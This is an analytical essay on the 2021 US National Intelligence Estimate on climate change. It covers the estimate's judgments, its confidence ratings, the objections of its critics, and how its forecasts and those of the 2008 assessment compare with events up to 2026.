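A week after taking office in January 2021, President Biden ordered the first National Intelligence Estimate on climate change, which the National Intelligence Council completed that October. The analysts expected climate change to do growing harm to American interests up to 2040, as countries quarrelled over emissions, neighbours competed for water and Arctic resources, and poor countries became less stable. They accepted federal scientists' high confidence in the forecasts of global warming, but had only low to moderate confidence in their own assessment of how it would affect American security. Some critics who had worked on climate inside the intelligence agencies thought the estimate was too mild.

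### Biden's order and the estimate's authors

Biden signed Executive Order 14008 on 27 January, giving the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to prepare an estimate of the "national and economic security impacts of climate change" (Federal Register, 2021). Avril Haines, the director, signed the estimate on 20 October, almost five months after the 27 May deadline. The White House announced it the next day, together with three other reports on climate and security.

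Biden had already answered part of the question in the order, which made climate "an essential element" of foreign policy and national security and described a threat to "our ability to live on planet Earth". Analysts who receive such an order know which answer would please the president. But these analysts never adopted his language about human survival, and they warned that pressing oil-exporting countries to give up fossil fuels faster could complicate relations with them and force tradeoffs with other national security goals. The administration wanted to apply that pressure, so it had little reason to want the warning published.

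The estimate also needed approval from the National Intelligence Board, which consists of the director and the heads of the agencies, according to *New National Intelligence Estimate on Climate Change* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. ODNI described the findings as the consensus of all 18 members of the intelligence community, and the published text records no dissent. Calder Walton told the Harvard Gazette that this was significant because there were "no naysayers".

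The agencies' unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems. All 18 took their climate science from the same few sources, so their agreement that the world is warming adds nothing to what the scientists had found. Their agreement on foreign politics is stronger evidence, because several agencies have their own experts and secret reporting on it. But when 18 agencies have to approve a text, they tend to cut any sentence that one of them strongly dislikes.

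The analysts relied on the IPCC, the US National Climate Assessment and the federal science agencies for the science. Seven federal bodies, including NASA and NOAA, reviewed the scientific passages through the Climate Security Advisory Council, which Congress created in 2019. Such a review might have caught the mistake about Asian warming in Fingar's 2008 statement.

### What the estimate covered

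The 2021 National Intelligence Estimate covers the effects of climate change abroad over the following 5 to 10 years and the decade after that, but not effects on the American homeland or Defense Department facilities. A hurricane that ruined harvests in Honduras and sent people north would be within its scope, but not the flooding of a Florida air base by the same hurricane. The analysts also assumed that no world event would devastate industry enough to cause a sharp, permanent drop in emissions.

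Other reports released that day filled some of the gap. The Pentagon analysed the risks to its strategy and missions, and the Department of Homeland Security published a framework for dealing with disasters at home. The framework is mostly a plan for what the department should do, so it cannot replace an estimate of the danger. A reader who wanted one judgment of the total threat to the United States had to assemble it from separate documents.

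Biden had also asked about economic security, but the analysts did not use that phrase when they described their task. They discussed the size of the economic losses in a one-page annex, where they called the effects up to 2040 "highly uncertain" and gave no figure, whereas Fingar had offered one model's result in 2008. They reported that many experts thought the standard models underestimated the risks, possibly greatly, because the models left out tipping points and anything else that was hard to quantify.

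### The three key judgments

The first key judgment is that geopolitical tensions are likely to grow as countries argue about who should cut emissions, who should pay and how quickly. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, more than 190 countries had promised to submit plans for cutting emissions, but the plans are voluntary and nobody enforces them. The analysts thought countries were unlikely to meet the agreement's goals collectively. China, which produced about 30 percent of global emissions, had promised to reach net zero by 2060 without publishing a detailed plan, and India would almost certainly emit more as its economy grew. Some governments had also used baselines that made their targets easier to meet. Russia measured its cuts from 1990, just before its economy collapsed, and Brazil had recalculated its 2005 emissions upwards.

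The analysts expected a second set of quarrels over the energy transition. China controlled more than half the world's processing capacity for many of the minerals used in batteries, solar panels and wind turbines. More than 20 countries earned over half their export revenue from fossil fuels, and most of them already had weak governments or unstable politics. The analysts put the effects of climate policy first and gave them almost half the main text, though they did not repeat the disputed 2008 suggestion that climate policy might matter more to American security than climate change itself. The emphasis was sensible, because judging what governments want and how they will bargain is ordinary intelligence work.

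The second key judgment is that the physical effects of climate change are likely to worsen disputes between states. In the Arctic, melting ice would open sea routes that shorten some voyages between Europe and Asia by about 40 percent. The added naval and commercial traffic would modestly increase the risk of miscalculation. The analysts also worried about shared rivers. Pakistan, for example, depends on water that flows from India and needs frequent Indian data to warn villages of floods. Nearly half the world's 263 international river basins have no agreement for managing them jointly. The analysts said climate forecasts were not precise enough to pinpoint where trouble would start, and they declined to project the number of climate migrants.

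The third key judgment is that developing countries will suffer most and are least able to adapt. The analysts named 11 countries of particular concern: Afghanistan, Burma, India, North Korea and Pakistan in Asia; Guatemala, Haiti, Honduras and Nicaragua in Central America and the Caribbean; and Colombia and Iraq. They also named two regions, Central Africa and the small island states of the Pacific. They expected no island nation to disappear by 2040, but they did expect waves to flood about a fifth of the land on low-lying islands every year and make groundwater salty.

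The National Intelligence Estimate's account of the 11 countries shows how one effect of climate change can worsen another. Many power stations need water for cooling, so a drought can force them to cut output in the hot weeks when people want more electricity. In Central America, where poor farmers make up 30 percent of the workforce, dry spells and heavy rain had ruined maize and bean crops for five years in a row. Farmers who give up may move to a city that has no jobs for them, or head for the US border.

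The analysts wrote that they chose countries that were highly exposed and poorly able to adapt, but only three of the 11, India, Iraq and Guatemala, were among the worst cases in the lists Columbia University researchers produced for the 2008 assessment. Different measures produce different lists, and the 2021 choice probably reflects American interests as well as vulnerability. Three of the countries have nuclear weapons, and several send migrants to the United States. Those interests are appropriate in a document about American security, but an aid agency looking for the people in most danger should not treat the list as a ranking.

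The analysts also left the official terms for probability out of some of their most serious warnings. They wrote of a "growing risk" of conflict over water and migration, and an "increasing chance" that countries would try to cool the planet on their own. These phrases give the direction of change but not the level. They could describe a rise from 1 to 2 percent or from 30 to 60, and an official deciding how much to spend on prevention would need to know which.

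### One country cooling the planet

Solar geoengineering means deliberately cooling the Earth, usually by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. The analysts were most concerned about stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft or balloons would spread tiny reflective particles high in the atmosphere, imitating the effect of a volcanic eruption. An intelligence report in April 2021 had mentioned that climate change might increase demand for such schemes, according to Axios' *Climate change is a major threat to stability, spy agencies say* (2021). In October the analysts went further and judged that the risk was growing that one country would test the technology on a large scale, and possibly deploy it, without anyone else's consent.

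The analysts considered a government that suffers badly from heat or rising seas and decides that efforts to cut emissions have failed. No international body regulates solar geoengineering or makes researchers disclose their work, so the government can go ahead, perhaps secretly. The particles it releases affect weather far beyond its borders, and may help some regions while harming others. If a neighbour's monsoon then fails, the neighbour may blame the programme, rightly or wrongly. The analysts thought such a unilateral effort would probably cause "blowback".

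Here climate change produces something close to a traditional threat, with an actor that has a capability and an intention, a secret worth discovering, and a government that diplomats can try to deter or persuade. Intelligence agencies could look for unusual aircraft orders or hidden research budgets, which climate scientists are badly placed to find. The subject may have appealed to the analysts partly for this reason. In 1974 CIA analysts had speculated in much the same way about melting the Arctic ice cap.

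### Confidence that falls along the chain

In 2008 the council had given its whole assessment a single confidence rating. In 2021 it rated the main parts of the argument separately.

| Subject | Confidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in global temperature over 20 years | High | Federal scientists' own rating |
| Regional extreme weather and other effects | Moderate | Federal scientists' own rating |
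| Pace of decarbonization | Moderate, lower after 2030 | Energy systems change slowly, but breakthroughs are hard to predict |
| Effects on US interests, and when and where tensions arise | Low to moderate | Human decisions are complex, and models of climate and society are hard to connect |

This was an improvement because sceptics could no longer use the weakest rating to dismiss the temperature forecast, and it was harder to use the strongest rating to support a prediction of war. The analysts also gave reasons for their ratings. Researchers at the National Intelligence University point out that the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons had included confidence language without explaining it.

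Uncertainty about the pace of decarbonization has little effect on the physical forecasts to 2040, because emissions cuts work too slowly to change the climate much by then. It matters more for the first key judgment, because governments would have less to argue about if the transition were fast and cheap.

An example with an invented country, events and numbers shows why the later ratings are so much lower. Suppose analysts want to know how likely warming is to lead to a drought, then a civil war, and then a large American mission in a poor country by 2040. They break this sequence into five steps and estimate the chance of each, assuming all the earlier steps have happened. Because they are unsure of these estimates, they also give a range.

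| Step | Best estimate | Plausible range | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world passes 1.5°C of warming | 95% | 93–97% | 95% |
| The country has a severe three-year drought | 60% | 40–80% | 57% |
| The government fails to import enough food | 50% | 30–70% | 28.5% |
| Hunger and protests lead to civil war | 30% | 10–50% | 8.6% |
| The United States sends a large mission | 40% | 20–60% | 3.4% |

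The last column comes from multiplying the estimates: 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.034. Each step is plausible, but the chance of all five is only about 3 percent, which intelligence analysts would have to call "almost no chance". If scientists became certain of the first step, the result would rise only to 3.6 percent. If analysts learned that the army was split and raised the chance of civil war from 30 to 60 percent, the result would double to 6.8 percent. Better knowledge of the country's politics would therefore improve this forecast much more than better climate measurements.

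Uncertainty compounds across the steps. Multiplying all the low figures gives 0.2 percent, and multiplying the high ones gives 16 percent. The analysts are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction at every step, but they could be if, for example, they consistently overrated the government's competence. Certainty about global warming would hardly narrow this range.

The 3 percent is the chance of one particular scenario, and officials care about others too. The government might collapse after a flood, or for reasons unrelated to the weather. Many other countries are also vulnerable. If 11 countries each had the same 3.4 percent chance, independently, the chance of the scenario happening in at least one would be about 32 percent. So analysts can reasonably warn of trouble somewhere without naming the place or the year. In reality the countries would not be independent, since a jump in world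 grain prices could hit several of them at once. Simultaneous crises are also harder to handle than the same number spread over 20 years.

### The views the analysts set aside

The analysts wrote that they were aware of "small minority scientific perspectives" but did not rely on them. These ranged from the view that climate change is nonexistent to the view that it is a "near-term existential threat to humanity".

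Leaving out the first group needs little defence, because the world had already warmed by 1.1°C. The second exclusion was more awkward, because several of the analysts' most important readers used similar language. The day before the estimate came out, the CIA's director, William Burns, called climate change "the biggest existential threat" facing human society, according to CBS News' *Intelligence community says climate change effects will "exacerbate risks"*. The next day Adam Schiff, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, also called it existential, in a statement published by YubaNet. These remarks do not strictly contradict the estimate, because politicians often use "existential" to mean very serious, and neither man said humanity might die out within 20 years.

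There are good reasons not to build an estimate on the most alarming view. The CIA did something like that in 1974, when it relied on Reid Bryson, and its analysts in 2021 were no better qualified to tell which minority view was right. Mainstream science is the best source of a baseline for people who can't judge the research themselves.

If the government wrongly dismissed the deniers, it would have prepared for some damage that never came, but if it wrongly dismissed the most worried scientists, the loss might be permanent. A 1 percent chance of a disaster a thousand times worse than the expected harm adds ten times the expected harm to the average loss. Since someone can always imagine a bigger disaster, that reasoning can justify alarm about almost anything, so analysts need evidence that the probability is not much smaller. They could have asked the scientists on the advisory council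 for a rough range for the probability, or for a list of observations that would raise it.

The more important omission is the wide range of outcomes between the mainstream forecast and human extinction, such as two or three major grain harvests failing in the same year or ocean currents changing abruptly. The analysts reported that risks "could be catastrophic" above 2°C if the climate has tipping points, and that on current trends the world would pass 2°C around the middle of the century, only about ten years after their forecast ends. A document meant to warn should use the mainstream view as its baseline and then separately examine what would happen if that view were too optimistic. The stress tests that the National Research Council recommended in 2013 were one way to do this. In the 2021 estimate, the worst cases appear mostly in the annexes, and the analysts did not work out how those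 cases would affect American security.

### What could change the assessment

In the first annex, the analysts described four developments that could overturn their main judgments. An earlier version of *ICD 203*, ODNI's analytic standards for the intelligence community, had given analysts a similar instruction, to identify indicators that would make a judgment more or less certain.

| Development | Judgment it would change |
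|---|---|
| A breakthrough in clean energy, such as nuclear fusion, or in removing carbon dioxide from the air | The energy transition is too slow to limit warming to 1.5°C |
| A global climate disaster that makes all countries act together | Countries will argue about who should act |
| Overt military action in the Arctic, especially by a country from outside the region | Arctic competition is unlikely to lead to outright conflict |
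| Geoengineering that cools the planet without disrupting the weather | Acting without global consent would raise tensions and risk blowback |

The list is useful because readers can check each item against the news. A clean-energy breakthrough, a unifying disaster or successful geoengineering would make the estimate too pessimistic about how governments behave, and only a clash in the Arctic would make it too optimistic. The disaster might begin with ice sheets melting much faster than expected, or with the approaching collapse of the Atlantic current that carries warm water north, which could change air temperatures in the North Atlantic by more than 7°C. The analysts included these events because they might bring countries together. They did not consider that the ice might melt early and governments might keep quarrelling, although that seems at least as likely.

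The second annex is a short history of climate modelling by an Energy Department official who sat on the advisory council. Today's models descend from work in the 1950s on where nuclear fallout would drift. They divide the world into a grid and solve equations for each cell. In 1990 the cells were 400 kilometres wide, too coarse to show a hurricane hitting a city. By 2021 most modelling centres used cells about 25 kilometres wide. To test a model, scientists start it several decades in the past and compare its results with what happened. The models do well on warming across continents but less well on regional details such as coastal rainfall and the retreat of Arctic ice. This is why the scientists have high confidence in projections of global temperature but moderate confidence in projections of regional extremes.

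The official also acknowledged that nobody could say when part of the climate would reach a tipping point, writing that the science was "still unable to adequately answer this question". The high confidence rating for global temperature therefore supports a forecast of fairly steady warming over 20 years, but it does not rule out an abrupt change in the Atlantic or the ice sheets. If scientists cannot date a tipping point, intelligence analysts cannot say how likely one is before 2040. A busy reader who sees no probability may assume it is close to zero, when it is unknown. The official's admission should have appeared beside the confidence ratings at the front, where more people would have read it.

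### The critics' case

Rod Schoonover, whose written testimony the White House had blocked in 2019, and Erin Sikorsky, another former intelligence officer, published the most direct criticism in Just Security's *Getting Climate Intelligence Right*. They thought the estimate was "almost certainly too conservative" about the scale of the danger and how soon shocks could arrive. They cited Iran, Algeria and Turkey, which had suffered climate-linked instability that summer but were not among the 11 countries. They also said the analysts had neglected how people increase their own vulnerability, for example by moving to exposed coasts.

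The missing countries are weaker evidence than they look. The list covered only the 11 countries judged least able to cope over 20 years, and a country outside that group can still have a bad summer. The analysts discussed Iran elsewhere, warning that drought, heat and bad water management would increase the risk of instability and local conflict. They also named Algeria among the oil and gas exporters most at risk from falling prices. The complaint about speed is harder to answer. *Redefining Security*, an independent critique published in Issues in Science and Technology in early 2022, notes that a chart near the front of the estimate shows risks to American interests rising steadily up to 2040. An official could easily conclude from it that the worst problems can wait until the 2030s. The best defence is that unpredictable shocks can't be drawn on a chart, but the analysts could have added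 a note saying that the risks would actually rise unevenly.

A related criticism concerns the phrase "threat multiplier." Before the estimate appeared, Busby (2020) argued in *It's Time We Think beyond "Threat Multiplier" to Address Climate and Security* that the phrase had been useful in 2007 because it let people connect climate with conflict without claiming that climate alone caused it. He thought research had since advanced and the framing should change too. The Quincy Institute's *Climate Change the Greatest National Security Threat to the United States* makes a similar but sharper argument against the Pentagon's companion report, saying it partly turns climate change into a driver of traditional threats instead of a threat in itself.

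The same objection applies to the intelligence estimate, which often uses the verb "exacerbate". If climate change matters only because it worsens existing threats, a heat wave that killed 100,000 people in a stable country would hardly count unless it led to riots, migration or a request for American help. The best reply comes from research on war. An article in War on the Rocks, an online security journal, argues that climate change probably affects conflict more through poverty, weak states and economic shocks than directly, and that the evidence is highly uncertain. This supports both the multiplier idea and the analysts' modest confidence, but only with respect to conflict. It doesn't justify leaving mass deaths from heat out of a national security assessment.

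Schoonover also wrote the CSIS criticism, with food security specialist Eilish Zembilci, so it should not count as a fully independent opinion. They argued that the analysts had said too little about food. Climate change can reduce harvests through pests and plant diseases as well as drought, and the locust outbreak of early 2020 was the worst in 25 years. They added that extreme weather can disrupt food supply chains. They also pointed out that the analysts had mentioned the loss of coral reefs, which support 500 million people, only in a table.

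CSIS itself answers much of its own criticism. The intelligence agencies had published a separate assessment of global food security in 2015, and in 2021 they chose to concentrate on geopolitics. The 2021 estimate also covered more than the criticism suggests, including failed crops in Central America, fish stocks moving north into the Arctic and the possible collapse of Pacific fisheries.

The point about supply chains still holds despite this reply, because it exposes a flaw in judging countries one at a time. The analysts described Egypt as less exposed to climate effects than many countries. But Egypt imports much of its wheat, and in 2010 drought and fires in Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan, along with heavy rain in Canada, helped raise world prices. Higher bread prices added to the discontent that led Egyptians to protest early the next year, as Issues in Science and Technology recounts.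 The uprising had many other causes, but an analyst who looked only at Egypt's own weather would have missed this one.

Schoonover and Sikorsky's last concern was whether anyone would act on the warnings. They credit a 1995 intelligence estimate with foreseeing an al-Qaeda attack on the United States, and they feared that the climate estimate would also go unheeded. They noted that the judgment that effects on the United States and others would be "massive" comes only at the very end of the main text. The analysts could fairly answer that they had excluded the homeland from their scope, but they still thought the judgment was worth making, and they put it on page 15, where few senior officials would read it.

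The comparison with 1995 is less apt for the president who ordered the estimate. Biden already described the danger in stronger terms than his analysts did, so he had little need for another warning. Guidance on priorities would have been more useful to him, such as which of the 11 countries were likely to reach a crisis first, or which weaknesses outside help could realistically fix. The analysts offered little of this beyond saying that building resilience in those countries would be especially helpful. A warning was more useful for officials who doubted that climate was a security problem at all, but they could cite the estimate's low to moderate confidence as a reason to do nothing.

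## How the forecasts compare with what had happened by 2026

The temperature forecasts of 2008 and 2021 have held up well, but the sea will probably rise further by 2030 than the 2008 assessment allowed for. An alarming 2008 figure about African harvests never had a sound basis. Most of the political judgments are too vague to score, though a 2021 State Department forecast about Europe was more specific and largely came true. No public record shows an official changing a decision because of any of these documents.

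| Forecast | Position in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2008: about 0.5°C of warming over two decades | Warming of about 0.27°C per decade | On course |
| 2008: sea-level rise of no more than 75 mm by 2030 | Probably 80–95 mm by 2030 | Too low |
| 2008: some rain-fed crop yields in Africa down by up to 50% by 2020 | Steep falls in drought years, but no lasting fall on that scale | No sound basis |
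| 2008: climate change alone unlikely to make any state fail by 2030 | No such case | Right so far, but hard to get wrong |
| 2021: 1.5°C around 2030 | Long-term warming of 1.37°C in 2025 | On course |
| 2021: Arctic competition almost certain to increase | More competition | Right, but largely for other reasons |
| 2021: cross-border migration will probably increase | More refugees, mainly from wars | Climate's share unknown |
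| 2021: growing risk of conflict over water | India has suspended a river treaty with Pakistan | Too vague |
| 2021: growing risk that one country tries geoengineering | No known large-scale test | Too vague |
| 2021 (State Department): climate policy likely to widen political divisions in Europe | Wider divisions | Largely right |

### Temperature and sea level

In 2008 Fingar told Congress to expect about half a degree of warming over the next two decades. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, 2026) estimates that human-caused warming reached 1.37°C above the 1850–1900 average in 2025 and was increasing by 0.27°C per decade. Twenty years at that rate would add 0.54°C. The rate was probably a little lower just after 2008, so warming between 2008 and 2028 should be close to half a degree.

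A footnote in Fingar's statement gives the average for 1980 to 1999 as the reference point, which confuses the comparison. By 2025 the world was about 0.8°C warmer than that average, so the forecast would be much too low if measured from it. The footnote also applies to his upper limit of 75 millimetres for sea-level rise, for which the starting date matters even more.

Satellites have measured sea level since 1993. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, reports in *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026) that the sea rose by 2.65 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2011 and by 4.75 millimetres a year from 2012 to 2025. At those rates, the sea rose 76 millimetres from the middle of 2008 to the end of 2025. This total is probably a little high, because heavy rain on land had left the sea unusually low in 2011, so a trend that starts soon afterwards looks steeper.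 WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) gives a rate of 3.9 millimetres a year for 2017 to 2026.

Another method is to take the total rise since 1993, which Inter Press Service reported as about 11 centimetres, and subtract the rise up to mid-2008.

| Starting point and method | Rise by the end of 2025 | When it passes 75 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2008, adding up the yearly rates | 76 mm | End of 2025 |
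| Mid-2008, subtracting from the total since 1993 | 64–69 mm | 2027 or 2028 |
| 1990, the middle of the footnote's period | About 115 mm | About 2016 |

The 75-millimetre ceiling is too low from any of these starting points. Fingar almost certainly meant a rise from 2008, rather than from 1990 as in the footnote. His own figures imply that the sea had already risen by about 52 millimetres between 1990 and mid-2008, which would have left 23 millimetres for the next 22 years. That is about 1 millimetre a year, and he had just told Congress that the rate was 3.

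On that reading the council allowed for about 3.5 millimetres a year, which left little room for the rise to speed up. The IPCC's 2007 projections had left out any further acceleration in the flow of ice sheets into the sea, because scientists could not yet model it. The IPCC said so, but the council omitted the warning when it turned the projection into "no greater than 75mm". Analysts who borrow a scientific baseline should also report what the scientists left out of it, even though an extra centimetre or two by 2030 will matter little to most coastal cities.

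In 2021 the National Intelligence Council seems to have made the opposite mistake, overstating sea-level rise. In an annex on events that could change its judgments, it wrote that models showed melting in Greenland and Antarctica raising the sea by "upwards of a quarter meter by 2040" if emissions were high. It gave no starting date. If the analysts meant 2021, the sea would have to rise by about 13 millimetres a year, around three times the present rate. Even counting from 1993, the total rise by 2040 would be only about 17 or 18 centimetres at present rates. Seven federal science bodies had reviewed the science behind the estimate.

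### Whether the world has reached 1.5°C

The 2021 analysts expected the world to reach 1.5°C of warming around 2030, but some individual years have already been about that warm. WMO estimates warming of 1.46°C in 2023, 1.55°C in 2024, 1.43°C in 2025 and 1.47°C in the first nine months of 2026, each ±0.13°C. The 2026 figure excludes an exceptionally hot October. The European Union's climate service, which uses its own data, considers it virtually certain that 2026 as a whole will exceed 1.5°C, according to Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026).

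A single year is a poor test of the forecasts, because an El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, can raise the global temperature for a year or so. One helped make 2024 the hottest year on record, and a very strong one is under way. The Paris Agreement's limits refer to an average over decades. The analysts' starting figure of 1.1°C was close to the average for 2011 to 2020, so they were probably forecasting the long-term level too.

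At 0.27°C per decade, warming would go from 1.37°C to 1.5°C in just under five years, reaching the limit in about 2030. Forster's range of 0.2 to 0.4°C per decade gives dates from about 2029 to 2032. Insurance Journal's *2025 Among World's Three Hottest Years on Record* (2026) reports that European forecasters think the world could pass the limit before 2030. The forecast therefore looks very good, but most of the credit belongs to NOAA, whose modelling the council cited and which any official could have asked directly.

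### The African harvest figure

Fingar also told Congress that yields from some rain-dependent crops in Africa could fall by up to 50 percent by 2020. The figure came from the IPCC's 2007 report, whose summary applied it to rain-fed farming "in some countries". The report's chapter on Africa cited only one source for it, an 11-page policy paper that Ali Agoumi, a Moroccan specialist, wrote for a Canadian research institute in 2003. The paper had not been peer-reviewed, and it covered Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia.

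The claim became broader at each step. A risk to three North African countries became a projection for unnamed African ones, and Fingar then changed "some countries" to some crops. He also put the figure directly after a sentence about severe losses in the Sahel, West Africa and southern Africa, none of which Agoumi had studied. A member of Congress could reasonably have concluded that half the harvest was at risk in places like Niger or Zambia.

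Critics noticed the weak source in February 2010, a few weeks after the IPCC had withdrawn its date for the loss of the Himalayan glaciers. Robert Watson, a former chairman of the IPCC, told The Sunday Times that such a projection should be based on peer-reviewed crop modelling and that he could see none supporting this one. Chris Field, who by then led the IPCC's work on climate impacts, also found no support for it in the report. This criticism came too late for the council's analysts in 2008, but they could have traced the reference to its source in an afternoon.

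The claim is hard to test against harvests since then. Morocco brought in about 10 million tonnes of cereals in 2018, about 3 million in the drought of 2020 and about 10 million again in 2021. Someone comparing 2018 with 2020 could have concluded that the forecast had come true, but the 2021 harvest would have contradicted them. In sub-Saharan Africa, average cereal yields rose slowly between 2000 and 2020. Climate change could still have done harm, because better seed and more fertiliser can raise yields while warming holds them back. The IPCC's 2022 report estimated that climate change had cut the growth of Africa's farm productivity by 34 percent since 1961. That is a serious loss, but it is measured against a world that had not warmed, whereas the 2008 figure sounded like a collapse in actual harvests.

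### Political forecasts that nobody can score

The 2021 forecast of a "growing risk of conflict over water" would look right if India and Pakistan went to war over water in 2035, but it would not look wrong if they signed a better treaty instead. A forecast becomes testable when it has a defined event, a date and a probability. The versions on the right below, including their numbers, are invented.

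| Original judgment | A version that could turn out wrong |
|---|---|
| Climate change alone is unlikely to trigger state failure | There is a 20% chance that at least three of these ten governments will lose control of their capitals by 2030. Without climate change we would say 15%. |
| Growing risk of conflict over water | There is a 10% chance that two states' armies will fight over a shared river by 2035 and kill at least 25 people. |
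| Growing risk of unilateral geoengineering | There is a 5% chance that by 2035 a government will put 10,000 tonnes of reflective particles into the stratosphere in one year without UN approval. |
| Cross-border migration probably will increase | More people will leave Guatemala and Honduras in the two years after a failed maize harvest than in other years. |

One outcome cannot refute a forecast of 10 percent. But if analysts gave 50 events a 10 percent chance each, about five should happen, and if 20 did, that would show the analysts had underestimated the danger. The first rewording also puts a number on how much climate change adds, which the council has never done in public.

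Events since 2021 have mostly fitted the analysts' general picture, though often for reasons they did not give. In April 2025 India suspended the treaty under which it shares the Indus and its tributaries with Pakistan. The analysts had singled out Pakistan's dependence on Indian water and river data, which was a real weakness. But India acted because gunmen had killed 26 people in Kashmir, and it used the water to put pressure on Pakistan. *The Climate Threat*, Hill's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, treats the Indus as a case where water is already worsening an older dispute, which seems fair.

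Arctic competition has also increased. Hill describes extensive Russian military and civilian building along the northern sea route, and China has acquired icebreakers. But the worst break in Arctic diplomacy came in 2022, when the other members of the Arctic Council stopped working with Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, which had little to do with Arctic ice.

The United States caused some of the other trouble. In January 2025 Donald Trump, then president-elect, refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, an ally. In October 2025 his administration threatened tariffs and port fees against countries that supported a carbon price on shipping, and governments postponed their vote by a year. The analysts had been right that countries would quarrel over climate policy and use economic pressure. But National Intelligence Estimates cover foreign developments, so none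 could have warned that the United States would use such pressure against supporters of a climate measure.

Forecasts about migration are difficult to check because nobody counts the people who left because of the climate in the way the UN refugee agency counts those who fled war or persecution. The agency's total rose from about 89 million at the end of 2021 to about 123 million three years later, largely because of the wars in Ukraine and Sudan. People can also have more than one reason to leave, as when a Honduran farmer flees both a third bad harvest and a gang.

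The nearest thing to a unilateral attempt at geoengineering came from Make Sunsets, a small American company that released a few balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico in April 2022. The amount was far too small to affect the climate, but the Mexican government announced a ban in January 2023, a few weeks after the press reported the launches. The analysts had mentioned that nonstate actors might act alone and had expected "blowback", so the episode counts slightly in their favour.

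### The State Department's forecast about Europe

The State Department's *Europe*, one of the four documents that the National Security Archive published in May 2026, contains a better political forecast. This short assessment, dated 29 October 2021, came from the bureau where Rod Schoonover had worked. It judged that dealing with climate change was likely to widen political divisions in Europe. It said that populist and radical parties were moving from denying climate science to attacking the cost of the energy transition, that member states could veto key parts of EU legislation, and that Germany's constitutional limit on public borrowing might clash with its climate plans.

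The point about Germany proved especially accurate. In November 2023 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the government could not move €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into its climate fund. The three governing parties argued over how to fill the gap, and their coalition collapsed a year later. The analysts had also reported a split in the European Commission over making road transport pay for its emissions. The EU adopted that measure in 2023, but in November 2025 its governments agreed to postpone the start by a year.

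The wider reaction that the analysts forecast also occurred. The Center for American Progress, a liberal research group in Washington, has collected cases from several European countries in which far-right populism and resistance to climate policy grew together. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a foundation linked to Germany's Greens, complained in November 2025 of recent retreats from the EU's climate programme. Jones and Youngs found in *Confronting Backlash Against Europe's Green Transition* (2025) that an increasingly diverse set of actors was driving the backlash, so it had spread beyond the parties the analysts named.

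The analysts were too pessimistic about EU lawmaking. They expected structural obstacles to hinder timely solutions, yet within about two years the EU had passed most of its plan to cut emissions by 55 percent. They also reported, without endorsing it, French officials' fear that a new protest movement would ruin Emmanuel Macron's chances of re-election. He won comfortably in April 2022.

The main forecast was not very daring either. French drivers had rioted over a fuel tax in 2018, and by October 2021 Poland and Hungary were already complaining about the EU's plans. The released passage describes a change that was already happening in populist parties' arguments, although the National Security Archive credits the analysts with warning of a rise in those parties. Officials blacked out part of the opening summary in the released document, so outsiders cannot fully assess it. Still, the analysts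 named mechanisms that might not have appeared. But they were analyzing ordinary politics over a few years, in countries with a free press and American embassies, which is much easier than judging how Central Africa will cope in 2040.

### The evidence that climate causes wars

The political judgments of 2008 and 2021 depend on a link between climate and conflict that researchers dispute. In a remark reposted by the news site CounterVortex, Marc Levy, who worked on Columbia University's studies for the 2008 assessment, said at the time that scientists had no "definitive answer" on whether climate change would make crises like Darfur more common.

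A year later Marshall Burke and colleagues published the kind of forecast the council had avoided. They compared African temperatures with civil wars since 1981, found more war in hotter years, and projected that warming would raise the incidence of civil war in Africa by about 54 percent by 2030. In 2010 the Norwegian political scientist Halvard Buhaug reported that the link disappeared when he used other definitions of civil war and other statistical models. A result that depends so much on the choice of definition and model is a weak basis for policy, but other researchers could check it.

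Both men later took part in a study that looked for common ground. For *Climate as a Risk Factor for Armed Conflict*, Mach and colleagues (2019) interviewed 11 experts at length, then brought them together for two days. The group included political scientists, economists and geographers, several of whom had disagreed in print. All agreed that climate had affected armed conflict within countries. Their best estimates of how much of the past century's conflict risk climate had influenced ranged from 3 to 20 percent. They thought poverty, weak states, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence mattered much more, and they were less certain about climate than about any other cause.

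The experts also estimated the chance that climate would substantially increase the risk of conflict. Their average estimates were 5 percent for the warming so far, 13 percent for 2°C of warming and 26 percent for 4°C. In the intelligence agencies' official vocabulary, 13 percent is "very unlikely" and 26 percent is "unlikely". The 11 experts had read much the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 11 separate findings. But they gave numbers on a question where the council had referred only to "growing risk".

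The council's own material allows another rough test. Of the 22 high-risk countries that did worst on Columbia's measures in 2008, at least six have had new or renewed civil wars since: Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Iraq, Sudan, Syria and Yemen. But the Columbia team had deliberately picked countries with violent neighbours, past crises or weak governments, so a list that ignored the climate might have done just as well. Testing this would require making two lists, one with climate data and one without, and comparing how well they predicted the wars.

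The current El Niño also offers a test. In 2011 Solomon Hsiang and two colleagues found that in tropical countries whose weather depends strongly on the Pacific, the yearly risk of a new civil conflict was about 3 percent in the cool phase and 6 percent during an El Niño. Among 90 such countries, that would mean about five new conflicts in an El Niño year instead of about three. WMO expects this El Niño to reach record strength by December 2026 and its effects to last well into 2027. One year would not be conclusive, because five conflicts could occur by chance, but an intelligence agency could publish its forecast now and check it in 2028.

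### Whether officials used the assessments

An accurate forecast can be useless if nobody acts on it or if its readers already knew what it contained. It is harder to find out whether anyone acted on a forecast than to check it against temperature records, because officials rarely record which document changed their minds.

There is little evidence that the 2008 assessment influenced what government agencies did. In November 2008 The Washington Times reported that military planners had in recent months discussed how extreme weather and rising seas might affect bases and equipment, and quoted Fingar on 63 coastal military sites in danger of flooding. The planners may have been responding to the assessment, but they would probably have held the same discussions without it, because Congress had passed a law in January, five months before the assessment was ready, that required the Pentagon to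 examine the effects of climate change on its work. The assessment may also have influenced the CIA's decision to open its climate centre 15 months later, though the agency has never said so.

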